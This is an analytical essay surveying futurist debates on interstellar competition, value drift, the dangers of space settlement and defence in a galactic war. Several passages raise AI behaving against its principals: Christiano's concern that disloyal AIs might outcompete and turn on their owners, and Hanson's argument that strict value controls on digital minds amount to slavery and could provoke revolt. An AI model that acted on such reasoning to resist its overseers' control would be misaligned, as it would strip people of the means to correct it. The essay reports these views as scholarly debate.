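In 2012, Shulman argued that colonists who wanted happy lives could win just as much of the universe as colonists who wanted only to expand. He imagined two civilisations setting out at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" care only about spreading as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians' best plan is to behave almost exactly like Locusts until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating happy people.

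The plan would barely slow colonisation. A self-copying probe needs an AI, maps of the sky and a huge technical library, and an instruction to switch to making happy lives later might increase this data by one part in a billion. Engines, shields and factories would weigh far more than the data, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and luck would make a much bigger difference than that.

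The table applies different handicaps to the two lineages from the start of this section:

| Handicap per period | Faster lineage's lead after 1,000 periods | Lead after one million periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21,000 to 1 | About 10<sup>4,321</sup> to 1 |
| 0.001% | 1.01 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| One in a trillion | 1.000000001 to 1 | 1.000001 to 1 |

With unlimited time and space, even the smallest handicap would eventually eliminate a group. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and we can reach only those within a few billion light years. The competition would therefore end before a handicap of one part in a trillion made any difference.

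The Eudaimonians would have to be ruthless at first. They would dismantle a solar system for rocket fuel if that gained them more stars than they lost. As the universe filled up, extra speed would gain them less, and they would stop, since they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached. Hanson agreed that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

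Shulman's plan also suggests a way out of Bostrom's scenarios. If unconscious machines compete best, people could let such machines compete while carrying their saved minds, then wake up when the competition ended. They would lose nothing by being unconscious in the meantime, provided the machines did wake them.

But not every group can postpone what it wants. A group that wants untouched wilderness cannot dismantle a solar system now and enjoy it later, and a group that believes it is wrong to create suffering workers cannot create them during the race and make up for it afterwards. Selection would still work against these groups, and against anyone who cared much more about the present than the distant future. Even the successful Eudaimonians could still end up splitting the universe about evenly with the Locusts.

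### Christiano on leaving competition to AI

Christiano proposes a similar separation that could begin on Earth. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he worries that people who spend all their time competing will become whatever kind of people win. He would like them to have time to think, learn and talk to one another so they can work out what they want.

One solution would be for everyone to stop competing while they thought. Christiano considers this very hard, because they would have to halt both war and any economic growth that might give someone an advantage. Instead, Alice and Bob could each have an AI that earned money, fought if necessary and kept its owner safe. Meanwhile, they could think at their own pace, and later tell the AIs how to use whatever the AIs had gained. This would work only if the AIs were loyal. If disloyal AIs competed better, Alice would be under pressure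 to use one, and it might then compete with her.

Persuasion is harder to separate from thinking. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments, but Bob may want to manipulate her, so each has a reason to become cleverer than the other as fast as possible. They could think separately for a long time, but they would learn less and might be enemies when they meet again. Christiano has no complete solution to this problem.

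He also admits that competition can be useful. It takes resources away from people who never think about what they want, whose communities believe nonsense, or who are so careless that they eventually build a disloyal AI. If AIs protected everyone's share regardless, such people could waste enormous resources. In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that good habits of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely through conquest, or because other societies feared conquest or wanted to match European living standards. Without such pressure, people might slide back into bad habits and stay there.

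Dai thinks that people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by reasoning badly. Christiano guesses that they would lose 10 per cent through mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent through harder ones. He thinks competition might prevent half of the easy mistakes but few of the hard ones. On his figures, competition would save about 5 per cent of the total, though neither he nor Dai has much evidence for his numbers.

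Christiano estimates that each year of delay in colonising space would lose around a billionth of the future's value, so ten years of thought would lose around a hundred-millionth. This assumes that nobody else sets off in the meantime. He expects people to reach strong agreements before they leave the solar system, whereas Hanson describes a race that begins without them.

### How much does it cost to keep values fixed?

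Shulman's and Christiano's arguments both depend on values surviving a long period of competition. Bostrom accepts that digital minds could almost eliminate copying errors. Sufficiently accurate copying could preserve values even over a very long journey. If probes crossed ten billion light years in hops of ten light years, they would copy their instructions a billion times in a row. If each copy had a one in a billion chance of losing the final instruction, only 37 per cent of lineages would still have it at the end. If the chance were one in a trillion, 99.9 per cent would, and error correction could reduce the losses much further.

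However, accurate copying would not stop minds from changing as they learn. Bostrom thinks preventing this completely might require a society that never experiments or reorganises, which he considers undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also happily give up all leisure to make more copies of themselves, so the wrong values would be present from the start. This last point does little to weaken Shulman's argument, because he assumes that the Locusts already exist and argues that they would gain almost nothing from their narrower aims.

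The main danger to Shulman's plan is that checking loyalty could slow growth. If the Eudaimonians have to test every new mind and this slows their growth by 1 per cent, the top row of the table applies again, and rivals who never test anyone will outnumber them by 21,000 to one after 1,000 periods. Deserters within the group could have the same effect. If one colonist in a million stopped testing and therefore grew 1 per cent faster, her descendants would be as numerous as all the others combined after about 1,400 periods.

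Nobody knows how much testing interstellar colonists would need. A probe that repeats the same simple task at every star might need almost none, while colonists who had to outwit rivals and adapt to unfamiliar conditions would need more. In another 1998 email, Hanson wrote that it was unclear how much such colonists would mutate. His general doubt that values can be separated from the rest of a mind suggests that they could need a lot of testing. Settled technology, which his model assumes, would help limit the testing needed, since colonists would have few inventions left to learn about.

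### Hanson's case for letting digital minds compete

Hanson thinks changing values, which have so far looked like a danger, may be the cure for a different danger. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that the world's dominant culture is drifting towards failure, because countries have become too similar and bad customs no longer ruin the societies that adopt them. His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population to shrink within a few decades and innovation to stall for a long time. Small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every 20 years, could replace today's culture within a few centuries.

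Hanson thinks digital minds might prevent this if they arrive within about 70 years. With wages at subsistence level, groups with harmful customs would quickly fail. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* predicts that selection would become much stronger. Variety might fall because cheap communication makes cultures more alike, or rise because different groups might adapt to digital life in different ways. The natural rate of drift would probably stay about the same relative to the speed of other changes.

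He therefore objects to strict controls on the values of digital minds. He likens them to slavery, and thinks they could make digital minds share our culture's decline and eventually revolt. People accept that their grandchildren will have different values, and he wants them to allow digital minds a similar amount of change, even if it happens much faster. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is a little more hopeful, because people who dislike unrestrained capitalism among humans seem more willing to accept it among AIs.

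Hanson expects colonists at his harsh, competitive frontier to find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives. If he is right, Bostrom's second scenario may be too gloomy, since minds that had evolved for hard work might enjoy it. This would not improve the first scenario, because nobody would be left to enjoy anything.

The main answer to Hanson is that a culture that spreads successfully need not be a good one. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody should welcome that outcome. In a passage that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes, MacAskill likewise denies that faster growth or higher fertility makes a society morally superior. Competition might eliminate a custom that leads to extinction, but it would also eliminate harmless pleasures that cost 1 per cent of income.

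The comparison with grandchildren is also doubtful. Human descendants inherit human emotions, which limit how strange their values can become, while digital minds could be far more varied. Hanson replies that humans are already capable of terrifying enough values. He also notes that farmers did not exterminate all foragers, nor have industrial societies exterminated farmers. But foragers survived mostly on land that farmers could not easily reach or did not want, and digital minds might want the whole Earth.

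If values are easy to fix, a society could stop its culture from drifting without competition, though it might preserve customs that were already harmful. If they are not, Hanson's remedy becomes more relevant, but so does Bostrom's warning about what it would select for. Hanson has recently put more hope in deliberate control. *The End Of Culture* rules out a return to harsh conditions or a world split into isolated societies, and says the most promising solutions would replace accidental selection with "deliberate steering". A reader of the post objected that a company can choose its members, leaders and goals, but a modern society cannot easily decide who should steer it. Rival groups that had failed to agree on a treaty would probably find that decision even harder.

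## Would settlements scattered across space become enemies?

Rivals who can neither agree nor defeat each other might move apart among the Milky Way's stars, which number at least 100 billion. Supporters of space settlement, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, have argued that spreading out would make human extinction less likely. Émile Torres and Daniel Deudney argue that it could make extinction more likely, because separated settlements would come to fear one another. Jordan Stone has since argued that a galaxy full of settlements would be in danger even if none of them wanted to harm the others.

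### Torres's case for delay

Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, made the argument in the journal Futures in 2018 and summarised it in Nautilus. It has four premises:

1. Settlers would diverge into different species and cultures.
2. Distance would prevent them from forming a common government.
3. Without a common government, mutual fear would lead them to arm and perhaps attack.
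4. Their weapons would make such wars catastrophic.

Torres concludes that humanity should put off settling space for as long as possible.

Natural selection would make settlers diverge slowly, but Torres expects them to change much faster by altering their own bodies and brains. Two peoples might have different emotions and lifespans, and be unable to learn each other's languages. One might doubt that the other was conscious, and feel no obligation to its members.

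A government needs police who arrive in time. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach it. News of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape mutual fear only by creating a ruler strong enough to keep the peace, whom he called Leviathan. Torres doubts that deterrence could keep the peace in space. With billions of species there, a victim might not know whom to punish, and a powerful enough first strike might leave nobody to retaliate. Even peaceful settlers might then attack a neighbour because it could become dangerous one day. Some scholars think that democracies and trading partners rarely fight each other, but Torres replies that settlements may not be democratic or have anything to trade.

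The weapons might include redirected asteroids and giant lasers. Torres also raises the possibility of vacuum decay, which a suicidal cult might trigger deliberately. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if a particle accelerator tipped one point into a more stable state, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

John Danaher sets out the argument step by step in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). He takes it to show that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that such a war is likely. He thinks isolation would probably reduce the danger, because neighbours 200 light years apart who share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about.

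Distance would make it harder to attack a settlement as well as to police it. Settlers 20 light years from Earth who decided to attack it would be acting on 20-year-old news, and their fleet, travelling at a quarter of the speed of light, would take another 80 years to arrive. By then Earth would have had a century to advance beyond what the settlers had seen, which should make them hesitate. But distance would also make it difficult for settlements to reassure each other, since one could build weapons for 20 years before a neighbour 20 light years away saw the first one.

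### Deudney's separate reasons

Deudney is a political scientist whose book *Dark Skies* inspired Torres before it came out in 2020. He is mainly concerned with settlements in the solar system, so much of his case does not depend on interstellar distances. In The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Al Globus, who defends space settlement, lists the six dangers that Deudney identifies:

| Danger | Deudney's rating | What he fears |
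|---|---|---|
| War | Catastrophic | Worlds and species fight one another along an endless frontier |
| Asteroid attack | Catastrophic | Someone uses equipment for deflecting asteroids to aim one at Earth |
| Loss of restraint | Serious | Military tension undermines treaties on nuclear weapons and other technologies |
| Totalitarianism | Serious | Threats from space push Earth towards a repressive world government |
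| New species | Existential | Posthuman settlers feel nothing for humans and wipe them out |
| Unknown dangers | Existential | More groups develop more technologies, and one causes a disaster nobody foresaw |

Globus thinks asteroids would make poor weapons. Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so engineers can make an asteroid miss by delaying it slightly. To hit Earth, they would have to predict its path precisely, often years ahead, while other people tracked it with telescopes. Nuclear weapons would be easier to aim and hide. But settlers could have those too, so this argument does little to ease worries about war. Crawford (2022), in a review of Deudney's *Dark Skies*, favours settlement but shares Deudney's worry that asteroids could be used as weapons. He thinks that if nobody can establish order in space, a deliberate strike in the next few centuries is almost certainly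 more likely than a natural impact that destroys civilisation.

Deudney also fears that space settlement could lead to totalitarianism, which is not part of Torres's argument. A world government with no outsiders would need no forces to defend itself against them, but once independent colonies existed, the need to resist them could make it repressive. Bryan Caplan worried about nearly the opposite, that a totalitarian world government would last longer with no free country outside it. Both could be right, because Deudney is explaining how such a government might arise and Caplan how it might survive.

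Crawford replies that a world government would need considerable central power anyway to deal with problems on Earth, and that colonies could join a federation from the start. He points out that Hawaii might as well be on Mars as far as American federal institutions are concerned, and that messages now cross the solar system much faster than they crossed the original thirteen states in 1787. This comparison works within the solar system, but a message to even the nearest other star would take more than four years. *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford's longer reply to Deudney, begins with Kant's view that states can escape the lawless condition of war only by forming an international state.

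According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney also fears that nobody on Earth could stop a distant colony from building a dangerous AI. He suggests that we may see no aliens because they either expanded and killed themselves, or recognised the danger and stayed home.

Deudney proposes that humanity not colonise Mars or the asteroids for at least several centuries, although he accepts that it must eventually leave Earth. Crawford worries that people might then miss a narrow opportunity to establish themselves elsewhere. Globus objects that Deudney never compares the dangers of settling space with those of staying on Earth, such as a nuclear war that settlements in space could survive. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) likewise complains that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that his policies would turn out better.

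### Ćirković's reply to Torres

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He accepts that settlers would become more diverse but disputes Torres's other three premises. He was still defending settlement on behalf of the whole species in *We the Living* (2026).

Ćirković argues that Torres's premise about fear treats posthumans as if they were humans. Aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection, and minds that reproduce by copying themselves might lack all three. His example is Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, whose digital citizens can send copies of themselves to other galaxies and later merge with any copies that are willing. He admits that posthumans could still disagree about goals and ideologies, but thinks anyone who expects this to lead to wars has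 to show why.

This answers only part of the premise. A security dilemma does not require aggressive instincts, only doubt about what others intend. Copying would not end natural selection either, since the fastest copiers would still spread. Ćirković relies on such selection elsewhere, when he argues that Torres exaggerates how many strange species there would be. He says a mind that wanted as many spaceships as possible would soon defeat one that wanted as many paperclips as possible. If he is right, the survivors would be the neighbours that others had most reason to fear.

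Ćirković also argues that Torres lumps together very different distances. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, which he compares with delays in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer than they do now. Delays would reach thousands or millions of years only across a galaxy or beyond.

Settlements around other stars would be harder to govern from a distance than historical empires were. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, in which he suggests that a government can cope with delays of up to about three months for a message and six months for an army. Mars falls within these limits, but Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, does not, because a question and its answer would take 8.4 years.

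Longer lives might make the 8.4-year wait for an answer easier to bear. For someone who lived 100,000 years, it would take up the same share of a lifetime as two and a half days do for a person who lives to 80. But a digital mind that thought 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience the wait as 8,400 years, and a war could be over before the answer came.

Ćirković regards galaxy-destroying weapons as fantasy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. He adds that nobody knows whether empty space can decay. But an attacker could kill everyone in the galaxy without moving any stars, so the calculation refutes only the claim that a weapon could literally destroy a galaxy.

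Torres also claimed that most germs harm only one species, which would let one posthuman species use them against another without risk to itself. Ćirković replies that such germs are a small minority. This is a fair correction about natural germs, but engineers might be able to design more selective ones.

Finally, he sees little for settlers to fight over. Even if they had claimed 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, about a billion would still be free. Taking one of those would be easier than invading a defended system, whose owners could destroy whatever the invaders wanted. People who wished to spread a faith could do it by radio. These are good reasons to doubt that greed or zeal would cause many interstellar wars. They do not rule out wars of fear, because a frightened attacker wants to eliminate its neighbour and may not care about the neighbour's wealth.

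### Is this an argument against diversity itself?

Ćirković objects that Torres's argument would apply just as well on Earth. In his summary, Torres argues that settling space leads to diversity, which leads to war and suffering, so people should not settle space. Ćirković replies that new technology and greater freedom will make people on Earth more diverse too, and that they will live much closer together, which makes it easier to attack one another. He concludes that anyone convinced by Torres should also want to suppress diversity on Earth, by force if necessary.

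Ćirković finds this conclusion repugnant. He points out that the wars of religion, the Holocaust and Stalin's purges came from attempts to impose uniformity, not from diversity. He also objects to Torres calling the loss of some freedoms a "minor cost" of having a Leviathan.

His parallel leaves out Torres's premise about distance. Torres thinks that diverse groups become dangerous when no authority can protect them from one another, and on Earth an authority often can. A government can stop its citizens from killing each other without making them alike. But Ćirković's charge is harder to answer when applied to Torres's recommendation that humanity wait for centuries before leaving Earth. Some people will want to leave sooner, and somebody will have to stop them. Any authority that could ground every ship for that long would be close to a singleton, and might never give up its power.

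Torres also assumes that no aliens are able to colonise the universe, an assumption Ćirković considers too uncertain to rely on. If such aliens exist and Torres is right about war, a humanity confined to Earth would be an easy target. If Torres is wrong about war, humanity might end up in a kind of zoo, surrounded by friendly neighbours who had settled the galaxy instead.

### Gottlieb's comparison with staying on Earth

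Gottlieb largely accepts that distance would prevent a common government between stars, but he denies that this decides the question. He asks whether each danger would be worse with settlement than without it. Divergence might be no worse, since people will probably alter their bodies and minds on Earth anyway, and isolated laboratories in space could be safer places to experiment. He also sees no reason why settlers would be more willing to build a dangerous superintelligence, because it would threaten them wherever they lived. But people on Earth have the same reason for caution, and companies there are trying to build one regardless.

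Gottlieb takes the danger of war more seriously. In *The Expanse*, a series of novels, people born in the asteroid belt grow physically different from those on Earth, reject its government and eventually bombard it with asteroids. He warns against putting much weight on fiction, but suspects the problem is real.

On the other hand, separate settlements would protect humanity from any disaster that struck only one place, but not from something like a hostile AI that could follow people anywhere.

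The answer also depends on how much weight one gives to suffering. Suppose, for illustration, that if humanity stays on Earth, it has a 50 per cent chance of extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a good future. If it settles space, it has a 75 per cent chance of a good future, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 15 per cent chance of endless war. Let a good future be worth 100 and extinction 0, so that staying is worth 50. If endless war is worth −100, settling is worth 60 and is the better choice. If endless war is worth −200, settling is worth 45 and staying is better. Gottlieb thinks humanity should settle space, but he says he is not especially confident.

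### Dangers that could spread from any settlement

In 2025 Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, argued that a civilisation spread across the galaxy would probably be doomed even without a war, because some disasters could begin in one star system and spread to all the others. Examples include vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Self-replicating machines could also travel from star to star destroying every civilisation they found, whether someone had built them to do so or a badly designed probe had changed over time. Stone thinks the most likely cause of such a disaster is someone trying to end enormous suffering elsewhere in the galaxy, but an accident could also cause one.

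Each new settlement makes humanity less vulnerable to local disasters, but also adds a place where a galaxy-wide disaster could start. Suppose there are 100 billion settled systems, and each has a one in a trillion chance per century of starting such a disaster. Over ten centuries, that makes a trillion chances for one to start. The probability that none does is (1 − 10<sup>−12</sup>)<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup>, which is almost exactly 1/e, or 37 per cent, so the probability of at least one is about 63 per cent.

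| Risk per system per century | Chance of catastrophe in one century | In ten centuries | In a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in 100 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 99.995% |
| One in 100 quadrillion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Ćirković tells readers not to worry about vacuum decay, citing a rule that people may accept a man-made risk if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid, traditionally put at about one in a million per century. Each system in the top row would be a million times safer than this rule requires, yet together they would have nearly a one in ten chance of catastrophe every century.

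Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's argument, used a simple model to show how settling more planets could first lower the risk of extinction and then raise it. In the model, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the rest. With one planet, the risk of extinction is about 10 per cent per century. It falls to about 1 per cent with two planets and reaches its lowest point, about seven in a million, with six, then rises to 63 per cent with a million.

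### Are the risks independent, and are they real?

These calculations treat each settlement's risk as independent. Settlements that kept the same founding values or ran copies of the same minds would tend to be safe or dangerous together. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that no system would ever start a disaster, and a 1 per cent chance that all of them share a flaw that makes each 100 times as risky as before. The average risk per system is still one in a trillion per century, but the chance of catastrophe within ten centuries falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Shared values could therefore make a galactic civilisation much safer, unless the founders had made a fatal mistake.

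The calculations also cover only the start of a disaster, not its spread. As far as anyone knows, nothing travels faster than light, so even vacuum decay would take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. Distant systems might have time to prepare for slower dangers. They would have no warning of vacuum decay, and could escape it only if the expansion of the universe had already carried them out of reach.

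Some of these disasters may not be physically possible. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible and strange matter a 20 per cent chance. Self-replicating machines are almost certainly possible, but Stone puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilisation at 75 per cent.

One commenter noted that the estimate for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it could happen at all. The people surveyed thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. The commenter countered that physicists can predict how a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms. Vacuum decay might similarly require conditions that no civilisation could ever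 create, in which case the number of settlements would make no difference.

In 2026 Stone estimated a 20 to 70 per cent chance, "depending on the day", that dangers of this kind are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation. Given that estimate, and a risk per system of one in a trillion if the dangers are real, the overall chance of catastrophe within ten centuries would be between 13 and 44 per cent.

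### What would a government of the galaxy need?

Stone's original remedy was a government that spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and that nobody could overthrow or evade. It would have to know every way of causing a galaxy-wide disaster, notice anyone who tried, and be able to stop them. It would also have to find any new alien civilisations and either absorb them or work with them. Stone admitted that this comes close to describing God, and thought people might have to build a superintelligence to do the job. Stone also thought they should ban interstellar travel until they had solved the problem. However, an early launch might be reversible, because later, faster ships could overtake it.

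Distance would be less of an obstacle to this government than to the one Torres had in mind. An AI guardian in each system could act without waiting for orders, and several commenters thought that AI monitors travelling with the settlers would be enough. But the guardians would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the chance that someone in a given system tries to cause a disaster is one in a million per century, and the system's guardian misses one attempt in a million. The risk per system is then one in a trillion per century, which again gives a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten centuries.

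In the 2026 sequel, Stone looked for alternatives. Disaster becomes almost inevitable when a galaxy contains many powerful groups that act independently, so people might avoid it by reducing the number of groups, their power, or their independence.

Settlements could limit how much each group owns, so that none has enough energy for the most dangerous experiments. The limit would need an enforcer with greater resources, which might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. Groups might also secretly pool their resources, and the limit would not stop anyone from building self-replicating machines if the machines needed little energy.

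Another option is to send the same AI to every star and update all the copies from one centre. This would make the settlements act alike, but a fault at the centre could ruin them all. Stone also suggests that advanced civilisations may come to agree on ethics by themselves, or at least agree not to risk destroying the galaxy. A single system that disagreed could still cause a disaster.

The remaining option is to have fewer independent groups. Machines could collect energy from most stars while people stayed in a few systems, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside.

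Stone does not choose between these plans, and thinks work on making AI safe is more useful for now. All the plans become harder if aliens exist, because humanity could not limit the number of alien civilisations or what they did. Stone concedes that humanity might then have to expand quickly to have any influence over them, which is close to Ćirković's answer to Torres.

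## Could an attacker conquer a prepared star system or galaxy?

Neighbours who fear each other are less likely to fight if neither could win. In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a war between two civilisations that had each taken over a whole galaxy and had nothing important left to invent. He concluded that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage. If he is right, far-future civilisations may mostly leave one another alone, and whoever settles a galaxy first may keep it. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented Millidge's analysis to a wider audience in March 2026.

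### Three ways to attack a galaxy

Millidge imagines a defender in the Milky Way and an equally strong attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that nothing can travel faster than light.

The attacker could surround its stars with solar collectors and use the energy to power lasers, which together might deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. The defender would have no warning, because no signal could arrive before the beam. But the attacker sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but an artificial habitat may have changed course at any time in those five million years.

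A habitat in open space could evade an attacker's beam with a tiny change of course. If it altered its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, it would end up about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from where the attacker expected it. A beam 600 kilometres across would need about 280 quadrillion shots to cover everywhere the habitat could be, which would take nine million years at 1,000 shots a second.

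The second weapon is a "relativistic kill vehicle", a projectile that travels at close to the speed of light. At nine-tenths of that speed, each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. The projectile can detect targets as it approaches and steer towards them, so moving habitats are also at risk. But the light from its launch arrives first. The projectile would take about 2.78 million years to cross 2.5 million light-years, so a defender who saw the launch would have roughly 280,000 years to prepare.

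Finally, the attacker could send an invasion fleet. Unlike a projectile, a fleet has to brake, which takes a lot of fuel and produces exhaust that the defender would see for thousands of years. To stop from nine-tenths of the speed of light, a ship with a perfect engine that emitted only light would need to start braking with a mass of 4.4 tonnes for every tonne it delivered. If its exhaust moved at a tenth of the speed of light, it would need about 2.5 million tonnes. The fleet would then be millions of years from its own supplies, facing an enemy with all its industry nearby. Millidge thinks invasion could work only after lasers and projectiles had badly damaged the defences.

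### How a defender would prepare

Millidge mainly advises the defender not to keep anything important in a predictable place. The defender should take the hydrogen out of its stars and divide it among billions of habitats, giving each enough fuel for billions of years. The habitats would change course at random every few thousand years. Anything that had to stay near a star or the black hole at the galaxy's centre would be expendable.

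To stop projectiles, the defender would place telescopes and sensors far outside the galaxy, and perhaps scatter dust along the likely routes to damage projectiles and make them glow. Lasers would then blind each projectile and push it slightly sideways. The defender doesn't have to destroy it, because space is so empty that a projectile knocked off course will probably never hit anything.

The defender would also hide weapons for retaliation and keep spare factories switched off and cold so that nobody could detect their heat. Patrols would search for self-copying machines that had got past the defences.

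Spreading out makes a civilisation safer but also slower. A very large mind works best if its parts are close together, because a round-trip signal between parts one light hour apart takes two hours. Spreading out also creates more separate groups that might come to disagree, so a government that wanted permanent unity might be reluctant to do it.

### Do the lasers work?

Millidge expects the lasers to need apertures, or openings, thousands of kilometres across. This is far too small, because all light spreads out as it travels. The smallest spot that a laser can make at a distance *L* has a radius of about

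*r* = 1.22 *λL* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *D* is the width of the aperture. For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres and a spot 300 kilometres in radius, *D* comes to about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> metres, or a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge's figure for telescopes is consistent with this. He says that seeing details one kilometre across in Andromeda would take an array about 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance, and the same formula gives almost exactly that.

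A civilisation that can enclose stars might still be able to build a laser a third of the Earth–Sun distance across. A solid disc that wide would have less than 1 per cent of the area of a shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

Two critiques of such weapons err in the other direction, by underestimating lasers. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's physics, says the laser would have to be 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> metres wide, which is at least 1,000 times the width given by the review's own formula. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that lasers are useless between galaxies, partly because the beam from a laser one kilometre wide would spread to three light years. The correct width is about 200 times the Earth–Sun distance. That is 1,000 times narrower, so the light would be a million times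 as intense.

Even a badly focused beam could destroy a planet. If all 10<sup>35</sup> watts came from lasers 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot would be about 14 million kilometres in radius and only a five-millionth of the power would hit the Earth. That would still be enough to blow the planet apart in about three hours. The greater difficulty would be keeping the lasers from melting. A mirror 1,000 kilometres wide that handled the whole output of one star would have to withstand light nearly eight million times as intense as at the Sun's surface, so the attacker would need much wider lasers.

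Millidge also says that a perfectly focused beam would destroy the Earth in ten microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds. Pulling the Earth apart takes about 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so a beam of 10<sup>35</sup> watts would need about two milliseconds, which is still too short for anyone on Earth to notice.

The anonymous review also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy could not be synchronised in time to act as one. This would matter if their light waves had to be exactly in step, but each star's array could focus its own beam, and the beams could overlap at the target. The lasers' owners could agree on the schedule hundreds of thousands of years in advance, since the targets would be stars and planets with predictable positions.

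### Can black holes stop a beam?

Millidge suggests that a defender with only one enemy could shelter important equipment behind a black hole. This is doubtful, because a black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards. The light crosses behind the hole and is most concentrated directly behind it, where the equipment would seem safest. An attacker who knew the hole's mass could aim slightly to one side and let gravity bend the beam onto the target.

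Black holes would not make good weapons either. Some of them shoot out narrow jets of matter and radiation, and *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers whether such a jet could be aimed at another galaxy. A jet from Andromeda that was one degree wide would be about 44,000 light years across when it reached the Milky Way. If it carried 10<sup>37</sup> watts, it would be almost 20 million times weaker than sunlight on Earth. Turning the jet towards a new target could take millions of years.

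### How cheap is it to deflect a projectile?

Much of the defender's advantage comes from how little energy it takes to push a projectile off course, though the anonymous review argues that Millidge underestimates the amount. Its example is a million-tonne projectile travelling at nine-tenths of the speed of light, which the defender engages one light hour away. Making it miss by 100 kilometres means pushing it sideways at 25 metres per second, which the review estimates would take 10<sup>20</sup> joules. Launching the projectile would take about 10<sup>26</sup> joules, so the defender would still use about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

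The review's example gives the defender too much time for the push, 4,000 seconds. Light from one light hour away takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, so a defender who first noticed the projectile at that distance would have only 400 seconds left. A laser beam fired immediately would reach it about 210 seconds before impact. The push would have to be about 19 times as strong, but it would still take only about 1/60,000 of the energy of the launch.

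An attacker could split each projectile into thousands of pieces just before it arrived. The defender would then have to track and aim at each piece separately, although the total mass to push would stay the same. The defence could therefore run out of time or telescopes long before it ran out of energy.

The review also criticises Millidge for assuming two equal sides, when most wars would be between unequal ones. But the difference in energy needed for attack and defence could make up for a large difference in size. If deflecting a projectile takes a thousandth of the energy of launching it, and an attacker with ten galaxies puts all its energy into launching projectiles, a defender with one galaxy needs only 1 per cent of its energy to stop them. The defender would also need enough working sensors, which the attacker would try to destroy first.

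### Machines that copy themselves

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* argues that the best weapon would be a small machine that copies itself on arrival. The attacker would need to send little energy across space, because the machines would use the defender's stars and planets. In the essay's example, a million machines reach the target after 25 million years, and each makes ten copies every 5,000 years. After another 55,000 years there are 10<sup>17</sup> machines, about half a million for every star.

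According to the essay, the defence would have to be perfect, because a single machine that got through could start the process again. But its growth figures are for machines that nobody interferes with. In a settled galaxy, other people would own the asteroids and planets, and any reasonable patrol would be faster than machines that took 5,000 years to multiply tenfold. The patrols would have to be local, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and a central government might not learn of an outbreak until it was out of control.

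The machines would also have to keep following their original instructions. According to the essay, cosmic rays would flip each bit of an unprotected memory about eight times during the journey, so the machines would have to repair their memories constantly. Even then, a machine that lost the instruction to destroy things but kept the instruction to copy itself would multiply faster than the others. The galaxy might fill with harmless machines that competed with the dangerous ones. An attacker that could prevent this would already know how to keep values fixed for millions of years, so stable civilisations would be especially dangerous users of such weapons.

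### Would a very long war pay?

Millidge's conclusion still largely holds after these corrections, at least for a civilisation that has already spread out. Lasers remain deadly to anything on a predictable path, but an attacker cannot find billions of moving habitats to aim them at, and projectiles require many more resources to launch than to deflect.

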